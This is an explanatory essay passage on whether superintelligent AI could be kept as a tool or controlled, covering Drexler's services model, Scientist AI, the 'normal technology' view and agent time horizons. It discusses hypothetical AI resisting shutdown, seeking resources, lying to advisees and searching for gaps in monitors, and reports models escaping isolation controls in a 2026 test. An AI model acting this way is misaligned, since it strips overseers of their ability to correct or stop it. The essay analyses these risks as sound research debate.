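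In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also objected to the common assumption that ordinary software is safe because it does what its programmers intended. He wrote that it often does something else, and that the results are tolerable only because the software is weak. A powerful search through an enormous number of plans may find one that reaches the target in a way no person would have considered or allowed. In one experiment he describes, an automated search for an oscillator circuit produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A sophisticated program might also plan its own search, and a good plan could include getting more computers or preventing interruptions, in which case the program would be acting as an agent before it had shown anyone a result.

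Karnofsky's design protects against part of this, because a person who reads an obviously harmful plan can refuse to carry it out, whereas an agent would already have started. It protects much less against a harmful plan that looks good, or against misbehaviour by the AI during the calculation.

Programmers can reduce the danger of manipulative advice by scoring it on its results if the client follows it, rather than on whatever happens after the client reads it, a distinction Drexler (2019) draws in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Suppose a medical adviser can recommend an unpleasant treatment that cures 90 per cent of the patients who take it, though only 30 per cent will agree to, or a pleasant one that cures 50 per cent and that 90 per cent will accept. The first method favours the unpleasant treatment, which cures 90 per cent of those who take it against 50 per cent for the other. The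 second favours the pleasant one, which would cure 45 per cent of all patients advised to take it, against 27 per cent. A kind doctor might choose the pleasant treatment too, but the second method also rewards an adviser for lying about the unpleasant treatment's side effects, since that would persuade more patients to accept the better cure. Drexler concedes that competition might still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

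Even careful scoring leaves a bias toward plans that keep the tool involved. *Tools versus agents* points out that a plan will be more efficient if the tool oversees it, so the tool will give high ranks to plans that bring people back for further advice. The tool need not have any preference about this, and the plans may be the best available, but a government that follows them will still come to depend on the tool.

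Karnofsky later became more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he had once guessed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one of them. He came to think that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence reassured him much less. He did not retract the claim that a tool would be safer than an agent.

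### How services could add up to superintelligence

Drexler wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. The report starts from how developers produce AI systems. Research and development breaks into separate jobs, such as devising training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of these requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up these jobs too, and each gain makes the next one quicker. The result would be Good's intelligence explosion, but it would come from specialised systems helping people build better ones, not from a machine rewriting itself.

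Drexler also separates learning from doing. A company that makes self-driving cars can collect experience from its whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, then train a new version centrally, test it and send it out. The cars on the road don't need to be able to train themselves. People learn and act with the same brain, and Drexler thinks this has misled writers about what a superintelligence would be like. In his model, a product doesn't change while people use it, so developers can test it thoroughly before release.

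Bostrom argued that special-purpose software could never cover a modern economy because the tasks are too numerous and change too quickly. Drexler responds with a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services, in which developing new services is itself a service. A hospital that needed software for a newly discovered disease would describe the job to a development service, which would ask questions, suggest designs, and then build, test, monitor and upgrade the system. The whole network of services could eventually supply any ability that AI can provide, even though no single system could do everything.

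His clearest example is a superhuman translator of written text, which might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry, psychology and engineering because people write about all of them. Its task would still be to turn one text into another and stop. If developers reward the system for translating well with little computing, any computing it uses for something else counts against it. The translator could know a great deal about how generals seize power and use that knowledge only to translate texts about coups accurately.

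Translation is a favourable case, however, because it rarely calls for months of independent work. Engineering is a harder test, since many stories of runaway AI begin with an order to design something complicated. Drexler argues that high-level design consists of distinct subtasks that are not agent-like. If a city wanted a new railway bridge, for example, it could divide the work like this:

| Service | What it receives | What it produces |
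|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The city's request | Questions for the city, then a specification |
| Concept design | The specification | Several outline designs |
| Structural analysis | One outline design | Predicted loads, weak points and lifetime |
| Costing | One outline design | Price and building time |
| Criticism | A design and its analysis | A list of faults and risks |
| Comparison | All the results | Options for the city's engineers |

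Each service takes in documents and produces documents, and none is scored on whether the city builds the bridge. Human guidance makes the product better, because only the city can say how much it would pay for a more beautiful bridge. Drexler also thinks that developers can prevent services from colluding. They can have several designers compete, have separate critics look for faults, and give each system different information and no memory of earlier dealings, so that nobody has to trust any one system completely. The protection is weaker if all the critics come from the same underlying model, since they may miss the same faults.

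Building a bridge divides easily into separate tasks because engineers have long divided it that way. A war or a company's response to a crisis changes from hour to hour, and someone has to make sure the parts of the plan still fit together. Drexler expects people to keep doing this, but a group of services does not automatically provide that coordination.

### Whether small goals stay small

Drexler accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue against the fear of AI takeover. If the thesis is right, even a superhuman system can have a goal that lasts only two seconds. A system with such a goal has very little reason to preserve itself or gather resources, and a service that tried to do either would do its job worse.

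A machine has more to gain from disabling its off switch when its task takes longer. Suppose that people switch a machine off about once a month, at unpredictable times, and that it scores 10 points for finishing its task and loses 1 point for disabling the switch. The chance that they interrupt a two-second translation is less than one in a million, so the loss from disabling the switch is more than 100,000 times the expected gain. For a three-month project, the chance of at least one interruption is about 95 per cent, so disabling the switch brings an expected gain of 9.5 points for the same 1-point loss.

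The task-specific approach works only if training leads the system to treat each job separately. An AI translator scored on all the translations it would ever produce would have an incentive to stay in service, even though each job is short. Developers would also have to resist making the jobs longer.

Drexler accepts that some pressure towards power remains, and compares it to a tropism, the tendency of a plant to grow towards light without planning to. For instance, companies will give more computers to the services that attract more customers, so the services that survive may look as if they had been seeking resources. He distinguishes this from having a will. The distinction matters when somebody tries to switch a service off, because a service without a will would not plan to resist.

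But a network of services that pass work to one another might behave like a company, whose employees also have limited jobs. No accounts clerk intends to dominate a market, yet the company as a whole may grow, lobby politicians and fight hard against closure. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study, which leaves a large gap in the case for safety.

Drexler also concedes that his model is partly a description of how developers build AI and partly a recommendation, so it could be a sound design but a poor forecast. He accepts that services would ease the problem of controlling general agents without solving it. They could also help people build dangerous agents, since a service that develops systems on request could develop those too. Drexler hopes that by the time such an agent appeared, superhuman security services would exist and could restrain it.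 This would require defenders to have the services first and to have used them to prepare.

### What language models changed

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought the report's general picture fitted quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined many specialised systems, but a single general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers adapted it to particular jobs with further training or written instructions, and Drexler took this as evidence that a model with general abilities can fill a narrow role.

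In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He still saw no compelling advantage in general agents, but they seemed easier to develop than he had supposed, and he thought somebody would probably build them. He also expected the most versatile services to function like general agents, with an internal structure that people could monitor and correct more easily.

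Language models also made it harder to say whether a superhuman system can lack aims of its own. A model that has only learned to predict text has no stable goal or personality. It can imitate a patient doctor or a tyrant, depending on the text it receives. Drexler wrote that such a model can readily play, and so become, a system that proposes plans for world conquest, which he called "far from reassuring". But the models had also learned a great deal about what people approve of, and another system could consult that knowledge before it acted. Drexler added that it would be useful to consult the law, since most nightmares about AI involve felonies.

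His description best fits models before further training. Developers have since trained many models to complete long tasks, and a model trained this way may pursue a goal much more persistently than a neutral imitator would.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants AI that has a language model's knowledge but doesn't imitate people who have goals. In 2023 he argued for AI that works like a scientist rather than an executive. He and his colleagues set out a design they call Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

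It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain a body of data and give each theory a probability. An inference system would use these theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. It would take an average over the theories instead of settling on one:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

The sign Σ adds together the results for all the theories. Suppose that most patients in a small drug trial recovered. The system gives a 70 per cent probability to the theory that the drug works and 30 per cent to the theory that the patients were recovering anyway. If the next patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovery under the first theory and 50 per cent under the second, the overall chance of recovery is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 per cent. Nobody could list every possible theory about the world, so a neural network would have to approximate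 the sum.

The system would treat what people write as evidence to be explained. An ordinary language model may learn to repeat a company's claim that its product is safe, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how likely the company was to make that claim even if the product were dangerous. Training would score an answer by how well it fits the evidence, never by what people did after reading it, so it should give the system no incentive to steer them. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas more power makes a misaligned agent more dangerous.

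Training might not produce such a system. A network trained to make honest predictions might learn to do something slightly different, as the key-collecting agent did. Hard questions may also require the system to plan its own calculations, which brings back Bostrom's worry about a search that manages itself.

In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. The paper is a research plan, and nobody has publicly shown that a predictor of this kind can match the leading agents at research. The closest successes are narrow systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than biologists can determine them in a laboratory and has no aim beyond the prediction. Among general systems, the best evidence is the language model before further training, which covers more subjects than any person knows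 about and has no stable goal. These examples suggest that a superhuman system without aims of its own is possible, but neither has to do months of original work, where planning would be hardest to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues would use a Scientist AI for scientific research, for working out how to build safe superintelligence, and as a guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If it were 1 in 1,000, an agent that took 700 actions, each with a risk right at the limit, would have about an even chance of causing serious harm at least once, assuming the risks were independent.

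An honest predictor can still influence people. If it publishes a forecast that a bank has a 60 per cent chance of failing, some customers will withdraw their money and the chance will rise. A forecast of 5 per cent may prove accurate because it keeps customers calm, and one of 95 per cent may prove accurate because it frightens them. Training that ignores consequences gives the system no incentive to choose the harmless forecast over the harmful one, or the reverse. The operators could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that answer would be less useful to a regulator who has to publish one.

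A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have another program carry out the action, feed back the result and ask again. This loop would need only a few lines of code, and it could turn a predictor that has no goals into a capable agent. Bostrom similarly noted in 2014 that a question-answering system could give step-by-step instructions for reaching a goal, or write the code for a system that would carry them out. Operators could screen out dangerous questions, but anyone who obtained a copy of the predictor could remove the screen.

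## Why do other experts expect people to stay in control?

Task-specific services and Scientist AI protect people only if developers choose those designs and keep to them. Other experts expect people to stay in control whatever designs developers choose. Some point to how societies have absorbed earlier technologies, some to the fact that machines did not evolve, and some to machines' need for electricity, chips and repairs.

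### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of the historical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They write that AI is a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A normal technology, in their sense, can still transform society, as electricity did.

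They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the other stages. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train their workers differently.

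The need for real-world experience also slows innovation. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from experience, but that took more than two decades because developers could move them onto harder roads only as fast as they safely could.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether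 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis.

Even where mistakes do little harm, many people try AI without using it much. According to an August 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now old and predates most use of agents that work unattended.

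In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor condense their thesis to the claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. This gives institutions many chances to step in. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design, just as rewriting its own code would not shorten a drug trial.

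### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They think power is what matters, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe their power more to tools and accumulated knowledge than to their brains. A modern engineer can do far more than a prehistoric hunter with much the same brain. They regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

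*The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay from May 2026, shows how easily intelligence is confused with power. If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining superintelligence this way assumes that it would be powerful, which is the point in dispute.

In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that what limits human performance depends on the task. In chess, people are limited by how fast they can calculate, and computers have far surpassed them. Writing has intrinsic limits, so there may be less room to surpass a good human author. Medical research is limited by a lack of knowledge, much of which has to come from experiments. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained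 people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Even if the second prediction comes true, an AI might still take over by appealing to people's interests instead. For example, the machine that Good imagined in 1970 recommended paying its operators well.

A larger problem with comparing AI to people who use AI is that people can become more capable without gaining control. Someone who plays chess with a strong program's help can match the program by accepting all its suggestions, but then the program is choosing the moves. The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. If people had to restrain the most capable AI systems, they would have to use weaker ones, or strong ones that they could not be sure would help.

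### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this does not seem particularly hard. Their case for safety does not depend on slow diffusion. They distrust alignment as a defence against misuse because a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one without information about who is asking and why. They also reject having a person approve every action, because the person soon approves actions without checking them, or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor.

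They prefer methods that engineers already use on other machines. Applied to the shopkeeper's assistant, which has access to a firm's email and bank account, these might work as follows:

| Method | What the shopkeeper could do |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Let the assistant pay suppliers from one account and keep it out of the payroll |
| Monitoring | Have a separate program flag unusual payments |
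| Circuit breaker | Stop all payments if it spends more than £2,000 in an hour |
| Fail-safe | Make orders wait for a person if the monitoring program crashes |
| Auditing | Ask an accountant to check a sample of its decisions every month |
| Formal verification | Hire an engineer to prove mathematically that the payment software enforces the limit |

None of this requires the assistant to have good values. Banks protect themselves against dishonest clerks in much the same way, and stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) notes that people earlier responded to the danger of fire with new building materials and regulations, and to the danger of cars with roads, rules and driving licences.

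Unlike fire, a superintelligent AI could search for gaps in the rules meant to control it. Suppose that three separate checks each miss one harmful action in ten. If the misses are independent, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. That is a reasonable estimate for accidents, but it would be far too low for a system that deliberately searched for actions that all three checks miss. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the same problem for the law. Licences, liability and sanctions work because the state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people in charge.

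There is already some evidence that skilled engineers can fail to control AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a security test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so defenders of the normal technology view can blame poor practice. But controlling AI without aligning it requires every developer with a dangerous system to follow good practice for as long as such systems exist.

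### Slow spread and lasting control

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't follow from their premises. According to the post, they reason that AI's effects will arrive gradually, so AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. The post accepts that the effects may be gradual at first and that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, but it rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

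A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, makes a related complaint. It interprets Narayanan as expecting steady progress over a few decades towards AGI, or something very like it, that can substitute for people in much of what they do. If so, "normal" seems the wrong word. A country that took 40 years to hand its ministries, courts and banks over to AI would have plenty of time to adapt, but AI would still end up running them.

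*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a simple way to state what is missing. It defines a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Capability here means what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and control means the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If capability rises by two units a year and control by one, the gap between them grows by ten units in ten years. If both rose at half that speed, the gap would grow by the same ten units in twenty years. Slow diffusion of AI therefore helps only if people use the time to improve control faster than capability grows.

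Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, and a wider gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate. Control can also be inadequate long before AI surpasses people at everything, if firms deploy a limited system widely enough or use it for important decisions.

How hard a superintelligence is to control also depends to a significant extent on how quickly AI reaches that level, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The journalist Derek Thompson calls the normal technology essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI, then asks what would follow if it were wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede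 in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong rather than partly wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan made a more important concession in the first half of 2026. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools have been superhuman at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them to repair their systems. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient before restricting what companies can release.

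They were writing about human attackers, but an AI system that had escaped its operators would not have to wait for a hospital to retrain its staff either. Slow diffusion therefore limits what AI could do against people much less than it limits what AI does on their behalf.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave open what would happen after superintelligence. Their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. If superintelligence did arrive, their argument gives good reason to expect that it would not transform the whole economy at once. Whether people kept control would depend on audits, permissions and fail-safes that no one has tested against anything so capable.

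### Machines that did not evolve

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. He says people have both because human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process, but engineers can build an intelligent machine without giving it ambition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that nobody has a reason to build it into a machine.

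Like Drexler's, this argument uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to reach the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. If intelligence does not determine goals, a superintelligence need not want to rule. Pinker is right that many popular stories about AI give machines the psychology of a human tyrant, and those stories are poor evidence of how AI would behave.

The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without any such psychology, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help it achieve most goals. Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and disables anyone who might switch it off.

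LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said engineers could add another safeguard if the machine misbehaved in a way nobody had foreseen. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system with a hard-wired module for its basic drives, which the system could not alter by learning.

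That may be a sound way to build AI, but it differs from LeCun's starting claim that machines have no drive to dominate. He ended by claiming that competent engineers will prevent machines from acquiring a reason to dominate. That depends on engineers defining harm precisely enough to write the definition into the machine, and noticing misbehaviour while they can still correct it.

Machines might acquire something like human drives without biological evolution. Language models learn from text by people who fear death and want status, so they can imitate both. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and armed forces could act as a kind of natural selection, favouring systems that act to preserve themselves. Developers can counteract both influences in training, but the fact that machines didn't evolve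 doesn't by itself remove them.

Pinker also objects that the takeover story requires people brilliant enough to design a superintelligence and stupid enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. But no single person has to be that stupid. A bank might automate its loans one year and its investments the next, and each decision could be sensible at the time.

The argument from evolution is a good reason not to expect a superintelligence to seek power for its own sake. But the system might still have goals that power would help it achieve, and an engineer would have to examine its training to find out.

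### Pulling the plug

AI systems also depend on people physically. In an article on the normal technology view, the publisher O'Reilly briefly advises anyone who notices an AI making paper clips to pull the plug. The more serious argument is that AI needs people's labour to keep running. A large model runs in data centres that need power stations, cooling equipment and technicians to replace failed parts. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. An AI that disabled its off switch would still need thousands of people to go to work, and if it killed them or provoked them to strike, it would soon stop running.

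AI's need for human workers is a good objection to any story in which a newly built system wipes out humanity within hours and then keeps running. An AI that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative, at least until robots could do the work. But that reason would weaken as people automated more jobs, and an AI that needed human workers could still give them orders.

The main reply is that people come to depend on AI too, which makes switching it off expensive. Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance that an AI system will cause a disaster costing £1,000 billion, which is an expected loss of £50 billion. If a shutdown would cost £20 billion, the government should shut it down. Ten years later, hospitals, banks and power companies may rely on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cost £80 billion. The same calculation would then favour leaving it on,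 even though the danger has not changed.

If AI threatened everyone's life, shutting it down would be justified despite almost any harm the shutdown caused. But ministers would have to believe the warning, and they would be weighing a disputed chance of disaster against the certainty that hospitals would close. They would also worry about rival countries that kept their own systems running.

The slow pace of institutional change, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, makes this problem worse. They say in the guide that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to get rid of it. A country could make AI easier to remove by keeping staff who can do the work by hand, much as hospitals keep generators for power cuts, but it would have to pay them even in years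 when nothing went wrong.

Speed is also a problem. O'Reilly worries less about an AI turning the world into paper clips than about scale, because AI can act in volumes and at speeds that people never could. Employers used to turn away qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, whereas a biased program could reject thousands before anybody looked at the results. With a superintelligence, people would also have to notice the problem before the system copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to protect it. *From Slaves to Synths?* describes the kill switch as "a comfort only while machines remain fallible". AI's physical dependence on human labour gives people real leverage while it still makes visible mistakes. They would have very little leverage over a superintelligence that made few mistakes, in an economy that could not run without it.

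### Doubts that superintelligence is coming

Some experts expect people to keep control because they don't expect superintelligence. In September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said online that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within years, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that if it is, building it would take many more key innovations. He says that making language models larger would not be enough, and that the hope that models will invent the rest themselves is a science-fiction idea from the 1960s. He blames the Hugging Face incident on negligence, and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing.

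LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of error on each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that runs its own code and fixes the errors that turn up breaks both assumptions, so the calculation is a weak guide to how reliable current agents are. LeCun's broader view, that AI needs a better model of the physical world than it can get from text, doesn't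 depend on this calculation.

Others doubt that self-improvement would lead so far. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

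However, confident claims about what language models cannot do may soon be outdated. One reader of Newport's essay objected that early in 2026 the best models scored no better than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and that by September they had completely solved it. Another replied that such tests measure well-contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence. Even a perfect score on games would not show that a system could run a laboratory or a government.

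Narayanan and Kapoor have never argued that AI's abilities will stop improving, although people often group them with experts who do. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, because how capable a new model is should not affect whether people accept their argument.

If Newport's argument is right, takeover is a less urgent concern, but the argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would be a tool. A commenter on his earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, agrees with him that language models are not on the path to superintelligence and that it will not arrive within five years. The commenter still works on making superintelligence safe, and strongly disagrees that these doubts are a reason to stop discussing it. If language models fall short, researchers will look for another method, and the systems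 they build with it may have goals too.

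## Are developers keeping AI confined to specific tasks?

To expect designers to confine AI to specific tasks is to predict what companies will build, so we can check it against their products up to late 2026. The prediction combines three questions: whether a system does one kind of task or many, how long it works without a person, and who chooses its goals. A system can be limited in one of these ways but not another. For example, a dishwasher works alone for two hours but does only one job and needs a person to start it, while a chatbot will discuss any subject but responds only when someone types.

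### Would competition favour agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons. One is that a person who has to approve every action slows the whole process down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the time that people take, and k is how many times faster the machine does the rest. Suppose a software repair takes ten hours, five to write and five for a colleague to review. An AI that writes ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed, because the review would still take five hours. As the AI gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so a firm that wants more speed has to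 shorten the review or drop it. Gwern adds that customers mostly want results, not advice. For example, people ask a map program for directions because they want to reach their destination.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A tool works with the data it receives, whereas an agent can look for the data it lacks, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard question. Similarly, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need.

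Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can limit itself to answering questions, so it can do whatever a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and it compares abilities without counting the harm from mistakes. A bank might sensibly buy the less capable system if the more capable one occasionally paid the wrong people. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

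Drexler argues the opposite in a chapter on competition. He agrees that speed will favour AI control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because anyone who waits for a person to decide will lose. But a strategy lasts for months or years, so its quality matters more than how quickly it is chosen. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person pick one. People can also decide in advance how to respond to emergencies. For example, American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler concludes that leaders who gave up strategic control would run growing risks for shrinking benefits, and he expects them to keep it unless somebody more powerful removes them.

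Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, poses a problem for Drexler's argument because it shows that a person choosing from excellent options can make the result worse. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, they picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings.

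But chess players agree on what counts as winning. When a government chooses between cheaper electricity and cleaner rivers, no program can show that it chose wrongly, because the choice depends partly on what people want. Drexler's argument is strong for decisions like that and much weaker where everyone accepts a single score, as traders do with profit. He and Gwern could both be right if companies hand over more and more of the work to AI while people keep choosing its purpose.

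### General models in narrow products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents that were on sale or freely available at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on three families of general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A program that answers customers' complaints and one that books flights may therefore run on the same model, with different instructions and permissions.

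HubSpot, which sells software to sales and marketing departments, lets customers create agents by filling in a template. Each agent works mainly with the customer's own databases and office tools. Permissions limit what the agent can do, but the underlying model could do far more. Drexler described this use of a general model in a narrow role in 2023. This confinement is weaker than that of a system that can only translate, because an administrator can remove the limits by changing a setting.

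The Index cannot show what share of all AI is general, because Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Many narrow systems exist, including AlphaFold, but two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI that is both general and autonomous. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could finish weeks-long tasks without supervision.

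In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. These answers are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Respondents may also have counted agents that sort invoices alongside agents that negotiate with suppliers.

### How long do they work alone?

The most quoted figure on this question is the 50 per cent time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a system will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best systems' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,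 METR later estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview.

An increase from 110 minutes to 16 hours is a little over three doublings, which would take about 22 months at the earlier rate. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025 and Mythos Preview 13 months later, in May 2026. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also reports a faster recent trend, with a doubling about every three and a half months.

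METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the failures were independent, the chance of completing all five would be about 3 per cent.

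The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the human standard to a new employee or a freelancer, who knows much less about a project than the people who run it. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons across the whole economy to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend is good evidence that AI can do longer technical tasks each year, but it does not measure how much of that work people let AI do unsupervised.

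Records of actual use show much shorter stretches. An Anthropic study, which Ftrain quotes, examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at a time when METR's highest estimate for a Claude model was nearly five hours. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes before Claude stopped, and most were far shorter. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR tests systems without interruptions or real stakes.

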